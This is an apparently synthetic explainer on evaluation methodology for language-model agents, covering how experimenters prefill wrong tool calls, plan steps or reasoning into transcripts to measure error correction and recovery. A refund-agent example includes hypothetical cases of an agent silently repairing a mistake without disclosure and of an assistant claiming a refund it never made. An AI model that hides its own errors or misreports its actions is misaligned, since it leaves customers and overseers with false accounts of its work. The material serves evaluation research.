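# Prefilling Wrong Actions and Reasoning Steps into Language-Model Agent Transcripts

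## What is a prefilled mistake in an agent's transcript?

A prefilled mistake is an error that an experimenter writes into the record of an AI agent's work and presents to the agent as its own. The agent is a large language model (a program that continues text) with access to tools, such as a database query or a payment function. The mistake can be a wrong action, a flawed plan step or a false piece of reasoning. The experimenter lets the model continue from there and can then check whether it notices and repairs the mistake, without having to wait for the model to make one.

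### How an agent runs

A language model cannot run a tool by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a loop in which an application runs tools for Claude models. The application first sends the model a list of tools and a user's request. The model replies with a structured call that names a tool and gives its arguments. The application executes the call, then sends a new request containing the original messages, the model's reply and the tool's result. The model then either makes another call or gives its final answer.

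The application has to send all of this again because the interface is stateless, meaning that nothing carries over from one request to the next. The model therefore works only from the transcript, which is everything it receives before its next step: instructions, user messages, its own past turns, tool calls and tool results. Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude* adds that the earlier assistant turns need not have come from Claude and that a developer may insert synthetic ones.

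Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, writes one round of the loop as

$$C_{t+1} = C_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

where $C_t$ is the transcript before step $t$, $a_t$ is the action that the model samples, $o_t$ is the observation that comes back from the tool, and $\oplus$ means that the application appends the pair to the end. To plant a mistake, the experimenter supplies the pair instead: a wrong action $a^{\times}$ and an observation $o^{\times}$ to go with it. The model then picks its next action on the basis of $C_t \oplus (a^{\times}, o^{\times})$.

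Each message in the transcript has a role, commonly system (the operator's instructions), user, assistant (the model) or tool (a tool's result). Software converts the list of messages into one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, and adds markers to show where each message begins and which role it has. The rules for this conversion are called the model's chat template. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that the markers differ between models, but every model is just continuing a sequence of tokens.

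The "assistant" label therefore does not prove that the model wrote the text. OpenAI (2024) defined the assistant role as text "sampled from the language model", but also noted that the application, not the model, sets the role. An experimenter who controls the application can label any text "assistant".

Many models write a chain of thought before they act or answer, in a marked part of the assistant turn called the reasoning block. For example, OpenAI's message format for its open gpt-oss models puts the chain of thought in an "analysis" channel and the text meant for the user in a "final" channel.

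A prefill is text that someone other than the model writes into the assistant's side of the transcript, and the model then continues from it. The simplest kind is the opening of a reply. In one of Anthropic's examples, the user asks for the Latin word for ant and offers three options. The developer begins the answer with a few words and an open bracket, so the model only has to supply the letter. Claude 4.6 and later models reject an unfinished last message like this, but they still accept complete assistant turns earlier in the transcript, which are enough for many agent experiments.

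### A refund for the wrong order

Suppose a shop runs a support agent with one tool that checks a customer's account and another that issues or reverses refunds. A customer asks for a refund on order 4417. The experimenter edits a transcript in which the agent handles this request correctly.

| Message | Role | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System | Help customers; verify identity before any refund | Unchanged |
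| 2 | User | Requests a refund for order 4417 | Unchanged |
| 3 | Assistant | Calls the account tool: verify the customer, fetch order 4417 | Unchanged |
| 4 | Tool | Identity confirmed; order 4417, a kettle, $38 | Unchanged |
| 5 | Assistant | Calls the refund tool for order 4417 | Calls the refund tool for order 4471 |
| 6 | Tool | $38 refunded on order 4417 | $112 refunded on order 4471 |

The layout follows Hugging Face's *Tool use*, which puts a call in an assistant message and its result in a separate message with the tool role. The experimenter has swapped two digits in message 5 and changed message 6 to match, so the call and its result agree with each other but not with the customer's request. A model that compares message 6 with messages 2 and 4 has two clues to the mistake, the order number and the amount.

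The experimenter now lets the model write message 7 and whatever comes after it. This text is the continuation, and it is the only part of the run that provides evidence about the model. The continuation might be silent about the mistake, with the model telling the customer that her refund for order 4417 has gone through. In fact, somebody else has the $112, and she will discover the error when no money arrives.

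The model may also repair the damage without disclosing the mistake. It reverses the refund on order 4471, issues the one on 4417 and tells the customer that her $38 is on its way. The message is accurate, but neither she nor the shop learns that the agent first refunded another customer's order. In a repair with disclosure, the model makes the same two calls and also reports that it had first refunded the wrong order.

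The quiet repair and the disclosed one leave the same balances, so a grader has to read the messages as well as the accounts to tell them apart. In a half-way case, the model refunds order 4417 but leaves the refund on 4471 in place. The customer has what she asked for, so the agent has recovered by a lenient criterion, which requires only that it reach the required outcome after the mistake. But it has not corrected the mistake, because the $112 is still gone. Readers therefore learn little from the claim that a model recovered unless they know what the experimenter required.

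On the same task, the prefilled mistake can instead be a flawed plan step. Right after message 2, before any tool has run, the experimenter adds an assistant message that plans to refund first and verify identity later, which contradicts the shop's rule in message 1. No money has moved yet, so the model has nothing to reverse and only has to abandon a plan that appears to be its own. If it follows the plan, each later call may be correct on its own (right tool, right order number), but the calls will be in the wrong order.

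To insert false reasoning, the experimenter writes in the reasoning block after message 4. The inserted text might say that the customer wants order 4471 refunded and that the account check has confirmed this order as hers. Messages 2 and 4 contradict both claims, and again no tool has acted on them. A prefill in the reasoning field leaves the block open, as Hugging Face notes of its own software, so the model can keep reasoning and retract the claims before it acts. If the prefill is in the visible reply, the software closes the reasoning block first, and the model cannot continue reasoning there.

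### Whose mistake it is

These planted mistakes are all off-policy text, meaning that someone other than the tested model wrote or edited them. On-policy text is what the tested model produced in that context. The same call to refund order 4471 would be on-policy if the model had swapped the digits itself and the experimenter had left the transcript unchanged.

To compare models of different sizes, Gumaan derived each failing call from the correct one by a fixed operation, such as dropping a required argument or making a tool's name plural, and gave every model the same items. Gumaan decided against collecting on-policy mistakes, which means running the agent until it fails and saving the failures. Larger models make rarer and harder mistakes, so the test cases would have differed between models, and the effect of size would have been mixed up with the difficulty of the cases. The drawback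 of Gumaan's method is that a planted call may be one that the tested model would never have written.

A planted wrong step is also easy to confuse with a corrupted tool result. Suppose the agent correctly requests a refund on order 4417 and the experimenter makes the tool return an error message. The agent has done nothing wrong, so it has to handle a fault in its environment rather than correct its own mistake.

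Huang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CRITICTOOL*, test the two situations separately. They take the first $k$ steps of a tool-using run, with $k$ chosen at random, and introduce an error at step $k$. An "internal model-driven error" is a mistake in the assistant's call. The call may use an unsuitable or nonexistent tool, omit a required parameter, add an irrelevant one, or give a parameter the wrong value, as in the refund of order 4471. The model should then recognise the error and issue a corrected call. In an "external environment error", the call is right but the response fails, for instance because the connection times out or the user lacks permission. The model should then retry the same call a limited number of times and, if that fails, skip the step or stop and ask the user for guidance.

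A model that is good at correcting faulty calls may still be poor at retrying calls that failed for outside reasons. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 80% on the arguments of its corrected calls but only 21% on retrying. A benchmark that combined the two into one score would not show this gap.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, studies an intermediate case. The model writes its first call, and Gurram changes one argument before the tool runs. For example, a request for the weather in London becomes a request for Manchester, and the agent receives the observation for Manchester. Because the change comes after the agent has written the call, the agent cannot reject the wrong argument and can only notice that the observation does not fit. In the refund example, the model would ask for a refund on 4417, but the tool would refund 4471.

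Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong final answers was 52.4% without such a change and 74.5% with it. The unchanged runs failed so often in part because the prompt did not show the agents which parameters the tools expected. The 22-point increase is good evidence that one bad argument early in a run does lasting harm. It does not measure how often agents fail to correct themselves, because the agents had not made the mistake and it was not attributed to them.

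### Where the method comes from

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used an early version of the technique to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning or is settled beforehand. They replaced one sentence of a chain of thought with a mistaken version, let the model continue from that point and checked whether the final answer changed, which happened far more often on some tasks than on others. They were reassured when the answer changed, because it meant that the model was probably not ignoring its reasoning. In a test of recovery, however, a model that follows the planted error to a wrong answer has failed. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, likewise notes that the earlier experiment measured consistency between steps and conclusions, not the ability to self-correct. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful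 Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports experiments closer to the present use, which alter a single number in a correct chain of thought, usually by no more than three, to see whether the model recovers.

The other early line of work studied mistakes that nobody had planted. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4, both since superseded, yes-or-no questions that the models tended to answer before explaining themselves. When the answer was wrong, the explanation usually included another false claim to support it. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave its factors as 13 × 745, but when asked separately, it answered that 13 is not a factor. In fresh sessions, ChatGPT identified 67% of its false supporting claims as false, and GPT-4 identified 87%. The study aimed to show that such claims need not come from a lack of knowledge,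 and that a model may make them to stay consistent with what it has already written. The errors were on-policy, meaning that the models generated them themselves, so the experimenters could not choose which mistakes appeared, although they chose the questions.

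## What does a fixed, faulty history isolate?

A prefilled mistake lets an experimenter measure how likely a model is to put things right after one particular error. In symbols, the quantity is

$$\rho(M, H_e) = \Pr(\text{model } M \text{ meets the criterion} \mid H_e)$$

where $H_e$ is a fixed transcript that contains the error $e$. The criterion may be correction or recovery. The experimenter lets the model continue from $H_e$ many times, or once from each of many such transcripts, and counts how often it meets the criterion.

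Ordinary task success mixes this quantity with two others:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = (1-\varepsilon)\,c + \varepsilon\,\bar\rho$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of runs in which the agent makes a mistake, $c$ is its success rate in the other runs, and $\bar\rho$ is its average success rate after a mistake of its own. Suppose two agents always succeed when they make no mistake. One makes a mistake in 20% of its runs and never recovers. The other makes a mistake in 50% of its runs and recovers in 60% of those. Both complete 80% of their tasks, but the first needs to recover more often and the second needs to make fewer mistakes.

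*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) separated competence from recovery by running each task twice with the same random seed, once normally and once with a fault. In the main experiment, a server carried out the agent's request but its confirmation got lost. This was a fault in the environment rather than a planted mistake, but the same logic applies. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the normal runs and 39.0% of the runs with a fault. The second figure includes tasks that the agents could not do even without the fault. Among the pairs in which the normal run succeeded, the success rate with the fault was 46.7%. On one task every normal run failed, so the recovery rate there is undefined.

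An agent can also pass a task's test while leaving damage from an earlier mistake. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) saved agents' runs just after a real mistake and had other models continue from there. In AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps, 40 of the 84 continuations that passed the task's test left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment.

### Why natural runs are not enough

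An experimenter could wait for agents to make mistakes and count how many they repair. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) did this in *When to Intervene?*, using 1,259 recorded runs, and found 1,403 errors. Three models working on the same pool of desktop tasks made 588, 343 and 271 of these errors, in roughly similar numbers of runs. Comparing their repair rates would therefore mean comparing how they handled different mistakes, made at different points.

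The comparison can even rank the models in the wrong order, because stronger models make fewer but harder mistakes, as Gumaan points out. In an invented example, a weak model makes 80 easy mistakes and 20 hard ones. It repairs 50% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, or 42 out of 100. A strong model makes 5 easy mistakes and 15 hard ones. It repairs 60% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, or 6 out of 20. The strong model is better at repairing both kinds, but its overall repair rate is 30%, compared with 42% for the weak model.

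Natural runs can also be misleading within a single model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites figures for SWE-agent, a coding agent, running on GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. The failed edit may have made later ones worse, or difficult code could have caused both the first failure and the later ones. The figures do not distinguish these explanations. Wang and colleagues note that errors do not occur at random in natural runs, whereas an experimenter who writes errors into the history controls which runs contain them. They therefore accept that design as support for a causal claim.

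Every model has to start from the same error and the same state, which includes the files, accounts and databases as well as the transcript. Dokme and colleagues restored a fresh copy of the saved environment before each run and verified it. They also checked beforehand whether each of their 129 errors could be fixed. For 57 they executed a fix, for 15 they proved from the environment's code that none existed, and for the other 57 they could not tell. No model corrected any of the 15 in any run, and without the check a reader might attribute those failures to the models.

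### What to compare it with

A recovery rate from a faulty history means little by itself. For the refund example, a sound test would use four versions of the transcript.

| Version | What the transcript shows |
|---|---|
| Planted mistake | The agent refunds order 4471, $112 |
| No mistake | The agent refunds order 4417, $38 |
| Neutral edit | The agent refunds order 4417, $38; two digits differ in a log number with no bearing on the task |
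| Another author | A user message reports that a colleague refunded order 4471, $112 |

The version without a mistake shows whether the model would have failed from this point anyway. In Gurram's experiment, for example, more than half of the unaltered runs ended in a wrong answer. This version also exposes false alarms. A model that reverses every refund in its history would score perfectly on the planted mistake, and only the correct transcript would show that it cannot tell a right refund from a wrong one.

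This control is also useful in long transcripts, because models can get worse simply as the text grows. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. In every turn, the model had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. When the history has no errors, a drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 is due to length. Any further drop after adding errors to a history of the same length is due to the errors.

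The neutral edit rules out effects of the editing itself. Inserted text may lengthen the transcript, break its style or push an important message further back, and any of these could worsen the model's performance even without a mistake. If the planted mistake is a flawed plan step, the neutral counterpart is a harmless plan step of the same length in the same place. It also has to fit the rest of the transcript. When Gumaan wrote alternative tool results for a failed call, he generated the success message from the call's own arguments, because a stock message naming a different person or file would have given the model a separate clue that something was wrong. Another version keeps the failed call but replaces the error message with a bare acknowledgement. This separates the effect of having the wrong call in the transcript from the effect of being told that it failed.

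Subtracting one version's success rate from another's gives an average effect, which does not show how many tasks the change helped and how many it harmed. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) makes this point about a different intervention, in which an agent fetches a fresh observation after a faulty one. If a planted mistake lowers success from 80% to 60%, it may have spoiled 20% of the tasks and helped with none. It may also have spoiled 30% and helped with 10%, perhaps because it prompted the model to check its work.

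### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

The version with another author instead addresses why a model fails to correct a mistake. The model may lack the knowledge to see that the step is wrong, or it may have the knowledge and not use it, which Tsui calls an activation failure. A model that lacks the knowledge needs to become more capable, while one that does not use it may only need different training or a prompt to check for errors.

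Tsui places the same error in the model's own turn and, separately, in the user's message, keeping the question and surrounding text identical. If the model corrects the user's error but not its own, it evidently had the knowledge to correct both. The self-correction blind spot score is based on this comparison. Zhang and colleagues used similar reasoning when they asked models, in fresh sessions, about the models' own false claims. If the model misses the error in both places, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have failed to use it either time.

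Tsui acknowledges that moving the error to the user's message changes both its role label and its position in the conversation, so the experiment cannot separate the two. He therefore claims an effect of conversational role and makes no claim about whether models recognise authorship. For agents, the format changes as well, because a user's message normally describes an action in words, whereas the agent's own turn contains a structured tool call.

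An agent also needs facts about the case. A model that knows how refunds work may still be unable to tell that 4471 is the wrong order if the transcript omits the customer's request. Dokme and colleagues give the same warning about their 57 fixable errors, noting that an executed fix proves a correction exists but not that the agent has the information to find it.

### Four steps to a recovery

To recover deliberately, an agent has to notice that something is wrong, locate the faulty step, repair the damage and finish the task. A single score doesn't show which of these stages failed. Dokme and colleagues distinguish them by starting the model from the same saved state with increasing amounts of help. In the first condition, the model continues without help. In the second, it learns that an earlier action was an error, and in the third, it also learns which action. In the last, it gets a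 repair plan that describes what the action changed, how to undo it where possible, and when to involve the user.

Across the 12 models, about 2% of runs corrected the error without help. The rate stayed there when the models received a notice or the error's location, but rose to 11% when they received a repair plan. So for most models, noticing and locating the error were not the only obstacles. The result does not show exactly what was missing, because the plan explains the damage as well as the repair, and a model might have needed only the explanation of the damage. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol was an exception on customer-service tasks, where its correction rate rose with each level of help, from 24% to 29%, 37% and 42%. This suggests that it sometimes failed without help because it did not notice or locate the error.

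A model can correct an error and still fail to finish the task. On the same tasks, Llama-3.3-70B, when given a plan, corrected 10 of the 38 errors but completed none of the recoveries, because the user's request remained unfulfilled each time.

Agents also don't always go through the steps in order. Duan and colleagues recorded recognition separately from repair and found that for 172 of the 725 repaired errors, the agent showed no visible sign of having recognised the error. They describe an agent that keeps switching between two product pages after it has all the information it needs, and then picks the right product. Conversely, with a repair plan, gpt-oss-20b acknowledged the error to the user in 61% of its customer-service runs but corrected it in none. Experimenters who want to know whether a model noticed a mistake therefore have to score that directly rather than infer it from the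 repair.

### What recovery is worth on a long task

Suppose a task has $N$ necessary steps, the agent gets each one right with probability $p$, and a single error ruins the task. The probability of success is then $p^N$. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate $s$ and solving for $N$ gives the formula that Sinha and colleagues derive:

$$N = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For $p = 0.99$ and $s = 0.5$ the result is about 69 steps, so an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error.

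Now let the agent repair a share $r$ of its errors immediately and at no cost. The effective accuracy of a step becomes

$$p' = p + r(1-p)$$

If the agent repairs half of its errors, $p'$ is 0.995 and the length rises to about 138 steps. If it repairs nine out of ten, $p'$ is 0.999 and the length is about 693. This arithmetic extends the formula of Sinha and colleagues, which assumes no self-correction, and is not one of their findings. Recovery is worth measuring separately because repairing half of the errors extends the task as much as making half as many.

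The arithmetic assumes that accuracy is the same at every step and does not depend on what came before, but Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy tends to fall as a task goes on. It also assumes that a repair takes no extra steps, leaves no damage behind and does not affect later steps.

Wang and colleagues don't assume that errors are repaired immediately. In their model, a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. After 100 steps, about 10% of runs have avoided irreversible failure if contaminated runs never become clean again, compared with about 60% if they have a 25% chance of becoming clean at each step. These parameters are illustrative, not measurements of real agents.

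### What the method leaves out

A planted-mistake test can help estimate $r$, the share of errors that an agent repairs, but not $p$, the rate at which the agent makes errors on its own. The experimenter put the mistake there, whether or not the agent would have made one.

It also cannot show which kinds of mistake are common, and this affects the average recovery rate. If $f_k$ is the share of an agent's mistakes that are of kind $k$, and $\rho_k$ is its recovery rate for that kind, then

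$$\bar\rho = \sum_k f_k\,\rho_k$$

The experiment estimates the $\rho_k$, but the $f_k$ have to come from natural runs. The choice of mistakes can change the result a lot. In one of Dokme and colleagues' environments, models with a repair plan corrected 57 of 156 unwanted changes to something outside the request, 11 of 48 actions on the wrong item and 2 of 24 wrong values. The last figure is rough because it rests on only two distinct mistakes, each given to 12 models. Still, the same models would have a much higher correction rate on a benchmark made up mostly of unwanted changes than on one made up mostly of wrong values.

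Reliability in deployment depends on all of these quantities and on whether users or other software catch the mistakes the agent misses. Tsui therefore describes the size of the blind spot as a property of the controlled design, not as an estimate of how often deployed models fail to correct themselves.

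## How are the wrong steps written and checked?

An experimenter can get a wrong step in four ways: apply a fixed rule to a correct step, ask a language model to write an error, take an error from a recorded run, or sample the tested model until it makes one. A rule gives the most control over the mistake, while the tested model's own errors are the most realistic. With any of these methods, the experimenter has to check the result, because a step that looks wrong may be harmless or impossible to repair.

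### Errors from a fixed rule

A rule breaks a correct tool call in one specific way. Gumaan wrote eight such rules, which he calls perturbation operators, for a simulated office whose twelve tools handle files, contacts, calendars and messages. The table applies six of them to the correct call from the refund example, `issue_refund(order='4417', amount=38.0, date='2026-10-07')`.

| Operator | Resulting call | Error |
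|---|---|---|
| Drop a required argument | `issue_refund(order='4417', date='2026-10-07')` | Missing argument |
| Make the tool's name plural | `issue_refunds(order='4417', amount=38.0, date='2026-10-07')` | Unknown tool |
| Rename an argument | `issue_refund(order_id='4417', amount=38.0, date='2026-10-07')` | Unexpected argument |
| Change a value's type | `issue_refund(order='4417', amount='38.0', date='2026-10-07')` | Wrong type |
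| Write the date as a person would | `issue_refund(order='4417', amount=38.0, date='October 7, 2026')` | Bad format |
| Invent an entity | `issue_refund(order='9999', amount=38.0, date='2026-10-07')` | No such order |

Of the other two operators, one puts a person's name where the tool expects an email address, and the other directs a write command at a read-only file. Gumaan also creates several mistakes from a single call. For example, he makes three failing versions of a call that looks up the contact Dana Bergmann: one renames the argument `name` to `contact_name`, one changes `find_contact` to `find_contacts`, and one looks up Alex Ramirez, who is not among the contacts.

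All eight operators produce calls that the software rejects with an error message. The environment doesn't change, so the agent only has to write a better call, with nothing to undo. Swapping two digits in an order number is an equally simple rule, but the resulting number, 4471, belongs to a real order, so the tool accepts the call and refunds $112. An agent that reads error messages well could pass every test in the table and still fail to notice the mistaken refund.

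Rules can also introduce errors into programs. Gumaan took short Python problems that come with a reference solution and tests, and made one edit to each solution, such as flipping a comparison, shifting an index or dropping a return statement. Rules for plain text can be even simpler. Tsui built a set of 286 trivial questions, SCLI5 (short for "Self-Correct Like I am 5"), in which the planted answer is off by one or is the wrong choice of two. For example, the planted answer to 1 + 1 is 3, and the planted letter after A is C. A model that doesn't correct such an error probably has the knowledge to fix it.

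Rules take little effort to apply, and the experimenter always knows the correct step because the rule starts from it. But the number of items can overstate the amount of evidence. Gumaan's 275 faulty tool calls come from only 58 tasks, and calls from the same task share a goal and most of their history. He therefore limited how many items each task could contribute and computed his margins of error over tasks instead of items.

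### Errors from a language model

It is hard to write a rule that produces a misunderstanding, so Tsui had a language model write the errors for his second dataset, GSM8K-SC. The dataset is based on GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems with worked solutions. He gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, the question, the correct steps and answer, the number of the step to alter, and a description of the kind of mistake he wanted. He asked for one mistake in that step and a final answer different from the correct one.

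The mistakes are of three kinds. Suppose a shop has 7 boxes of 12 pencils and sells 3 pencils. The correct solution is 7 × 12 = 84, then 84 − 3 = 81. A "problem representation" error is a misreading of the question, such as taking the 3 as boxes, which leaves 48 pencils. A planning error is a choice of the wrong operation, such as adding the 3 to get 87. An execution error is an arithmetic mistake in carrying out the right plan, such as calculating 84 − 3 as 82.

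Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, then checked each item. It received the question, a description of the mistake and the flawed reasoning, and had to work out the number that reasoning leads to. In the pencil example, 87 means the planning error carries through to the answer, while 81 means something later in the text has cancelled it out. This check is useful, but because Gemini is given the mistake and asked for the result that follows from it, a matching number doesn't rule out a second mistake that GPT-4.1 added by accident. The final dataset has 1,313 items.

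In *ToolCritic* (a different project from CRITICTOOL), Hamad, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a similar procedure for agents, to create training data for a model that detects tool-use errors in conversations between a user and an assistant. They wrote five to seven examples by hand for each of eight error types. They then showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet these examples and a correct dialogue, and asked it to insert one error at a randomly chosen turn. This produced 300 faulty dialogues of each type, each with a label and an explanation of the error.

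A rule could have produced some of these types, such as an incorrect required argument. Others need new text that fits the conversation. In the refund example, the assistant might tell the customer that her money is on its way without calling the refund tool. Or it might call the account tool, receive confirmation of her identity, and tell her that the check failed.

In premature invocation, one of the eight types, the assistant calls a tool before it has all the necessary information from the user. This is close to a flawed plan step because the call comes too early. An experimenter could write a flawed plan for the refund agent similarly, by giving a model the correct plan (verify identity, then refund) and asking it to change only the order. The shop's written rule then provides an independent way to check whether the new plan is wrong.

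Hamad and colleagues checked quality by reading ten random dialogues of each type. If more than one did not fit the definition of the error, they rewrote the prompt and generated the data again. They conclude that at most 10% of the labels are wrong, but a sample of ten is too small to establish that. If a fifth of the dialogues of some type were faulty, a random sample of ten would still include at most one faulty dialogue about 38% of the time. That much noise may be tolerable in training data, but in a test of recovery, each faulty item may lower a model's score even when the model responded correctly.

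### Errors from recorded runs

The experimenter can take errors from runs that went wrong instead of writing them. Tsui's third dataset, PRM800K-SC, consists of 448 maths solutions in which a language model made an error. SecondChance likewise takes errors from agent runs.

A recorded error is realistic for the model that made it, but a different model might never make it. CRITICTOOL's errors are more artificial, because Huang and colleagues take the context from a run but insert the mistake themselves. Several of their error types match Gumaan's operators.

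Testing a model on its own recorded errors removes the mismatch but creates a selection problem. Tsui collected errors that the tested models had made and had not corrected. The rate at which the models corrected these errors in their own turn was therefore zero by construction, which made the blind spot score meaningless for these items. To measure recovery fairly, an experimenter would have to save every error, including those the model soon fixed, and cut each run immediately after the error.

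### Errors resampled from the tested model

An experimenter can find a model's wrong steps faster than by waiting for it to fail if they return to one step of a correct run and sample the model's next action several times. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) does this to train agents rather than test them. At each step of an expert's successful runs, it samples four actions from the model in training, picks a wrong one, and trains the model to prefer the expert's action.

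The method discards any action that the software cannot parse and any that matches the expert's action, meaning it calls the same tool with the same arguments, ignoring formatting differences. It then keeps the remaining action to which the model assigned the highest probability, or skips the step if none remain. At message 5 of the refund example, the four samples might be two correct refunds with their arguments in different orders, one call with a missing bracket, and one refund of order 4471. The method would keep the refund of order 4471.

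This procedure could supply planted mistakes that the tested model is likely to make, but it would need two additions. Chen and Yuille never execute the wrong action, so an experimenter would have to run the call to get a tool result. The experimenter would also have to check that the action is wrong, because the filter establishes only that it differs from the expert's. For example, an agent that looked up order 4417 a second time before refunding it would differ from the expert without making a real mistake.

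Resampling also brings back the problem of comparing models on different mistakes, because a strong model's four samples may include a wrong choice only at the hardest steps.

Chen and Yuille do insert mistakes elsewhere in their method, in what they call recovery-style contexts. They place an earlier wrong action and its correction before the current step, and keep the expert's original action as the target. For example, the history might show the refund agent looking up the wrong order and then the right one, and the model would then have to issue the correct refund. This trains the model to continue normally after a mistake that has already been corrected.

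The benefit showed up mainly when the test conditions changed. On StableToolBench, a tool-use benchmark, a two-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 90.9% after the full training and 89.2% after training without these contexts. On an altered version of the benchmark, with changes such as renamed tools, the scores were 85.5% and 78.5%, respectively. These scores do not measure whether the model can correct an unresolved mistake, because the inserted histories always contained the correction.

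### Five checks

A planted step has to be wrong, or a model that sensibly carries on will be marked as having missed an error. For tool calls, Gumaan verified that every operator triggers the type of error it is supposed to. For programs, he kept an edited solution only if it failed the tests and the original passed them. Changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" may not change the result for any test input, so the tests would not demonstrate a mistake. If the original also fails, the fault may lie in the tests.

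The mistake also has to affect the outcome, or a model that ignores it will reach the right result and seem to have recovered. Gemini's check of GSM8K-SC guards against this. For an agent, the experimenter can plant the mistake, carry out the remaining steps of the correct run, and see whether the task fails. The task's test has to cover side effects, or the mistaken refund on order 4471 will look harmless once the agent has also refunded the correct order, 4417.

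The model must also be able to repair the mistake, or the experiment will count an impossible task as the model's failure. A mistake in a maths solution is always repairable, because nothing has happened outside the text. With rejected tool calls, the experimenter already has the correct call and can run it to check that it still works. Accepted calls are harder to repair, because the agent can reverse the refund on order 4471 only if the tool allows reversals. The most direct check is to execute a repair, as Dokme and colleagues did.

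The planted error should also be the only unresolved error in the transcript. With two errors, a model might repair the planted one and fail because of the other, or notice the other and get credit for the planted one. A single edit to a verified solution meets this condition almost automatically. Recorded runs often don't meet it, and Duan and colleagues found more than one error per run on average. Model-written errors meet it less reliably than single edits but more reliably than recorded runs. Hamad and colleagues note that one error often causes others in the same turn, as when an assistant calls a tool too early and therefore leaves out arguments the user has not yet supplied. Their detector reports only the primary error, but designers of a recovery test must also decide whether the model has to repair the consequences.

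Finally, the text around the mistake must not reveal it, which is why the refund example changes the tool result along with the call. If the old result stayed, a model could react to the mismatch between the call and the result without comparing the order with the customer's request.

There are two ways to avoid such clues in later text. Hamad and colleagues discard everything after the faulty turn, which reliably avoids the clues but only tests whether the model reacts immediately. In GSM8K-SC, GPT-4.1 continues the reasoning to a wrong answer, so the model being tested sees both the mistake and the steps built on it. But each rewritten step could introduce an unintended error, which makes it harder to guarantee that there is only one.

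Chen and Yuille found that a right and a wrong action may differ in format as well as in the decision behind them, and that a model can then learn to prefer a style of writing. They put both actions into the same format before training on them. A planted call should likewise follow the format of the agent's other calls. Subtler differences in style might still reveal that someone else wrote the step, and no simple formatting rule removes them.

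### Control against realism

Gumaan chose his operators to match the mistakes that small models make, and his data can be used to check how well they match. Before the failed call appeared in the transcript, none of his six models would have written it on any item if they had always chosen the most likely next token. He also measured the failed call's share of the total probability each model gave to four options: the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls. This share averaged 14% for SmolLM2-135M, the smallest model, and 0.6% for Qwen3-0.6B, so the same mistakes were much more natural for some models than for others.

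The eight operators also miss a common failure, in which the model writes ordinary prose where the software expects a tool call, because each operator turns one call into another. When Gumaan let a small Qwen model run freely, 18% of its actions failed this way. In one case the model said it had cancelled a meeting but never called the tool to do so. Hamad and colleagues, who started from a list of ways assistants fail in conversation, do include this mistake among their error types.

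Some indirect evidence suggests that their model-written errors resemble real ones. Their detector, trained on the faulty dialogues and an equal number of correct ones, gave feedback to other language models on new dialogues, where the models made the mistakes themselves. Success rates rose by up to 13% over baselines that included asking the models to correct themselves. A detector that had learned only the quirks of Claude's invented errors would probably not have helped this much. However, the result doesn't show how often each of the eight error types occurs in practice, and the new dialogues came from the same dataset as the training data.

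The source of the errors can greatly affect a comparison between models. On the rule-written errors of SCLI5, Tsui found that Llama 4 Scout reached the right answer 98% of the time after a planted error in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B, with thinking mode off, did so 0.4% of the time. On the recorded errors of PRM800K-SC, the two were almost level, at 26% and 25%. The questions in the two datasets differ as much as the errors do, so the source of the errors may not be the reason, but the first result was still a poor guide to the second.

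Rule-written errors are better for comparing models or measuring the effect of one change to the transcript, because every model gets the same item and the experimenter knows exactly what is wrong with it. Tsui also prefers off-policy errors for distinguishing knowledge a model lacks from knowledge it has but doesn't use. Recorded or resampled errors are better for estimating how a particular agent copes with the mistakes it actually makes, though there will be fewer of them and each needs more checking. An experimenter can also plant a rule-written error and a resampled one at the same step of the same task. If the model recovers equally often from both across many tasks, the rule-written errors are probably good enough for that model.

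## Where in the chat template can a wrong step be placed?

An experimenter can put a wrong step in an unfinished assistant message, a finished past turn, an open reasoning block, a closed reasoning block, or a tool call followed by its result. The choice affects the outcome because a language model writes one token at a time, drawing each from

$$\Pr(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is the whole transcript after the chat template has turned it into tokens. The position of the planted step determines how this sequence ends, and so which responses can begin naturally. The table shows the five endings for the mistaken refund of order 4471. It describes the template's markers in words because they differ between models.

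| Position | How the token sequence ends | What the model writes next |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished message | Marker that opens the assistant's turn; "I'll refund order 4471, since" | The next word of the sentence |
| Finished past turn | "I've refunded order 4471."; marker that ends the turn; the customer's next message; marker that opens a new assistant turn | The first word of a new reply |
| Open reasoning block | Marker that opens the reasoning; "The customer wants order 4471 refunded, so" | The next word of the reasoning |
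| Closed reasoning block | The same reasoning, completed; marker that ends the reasoning | The start of the visible reply or of a tool call |
| Tool call and result | Call to refund order 4471; result "$112 refunded"; marker that opens a new assistant turn | The start of new reasoning, a reply or another call |

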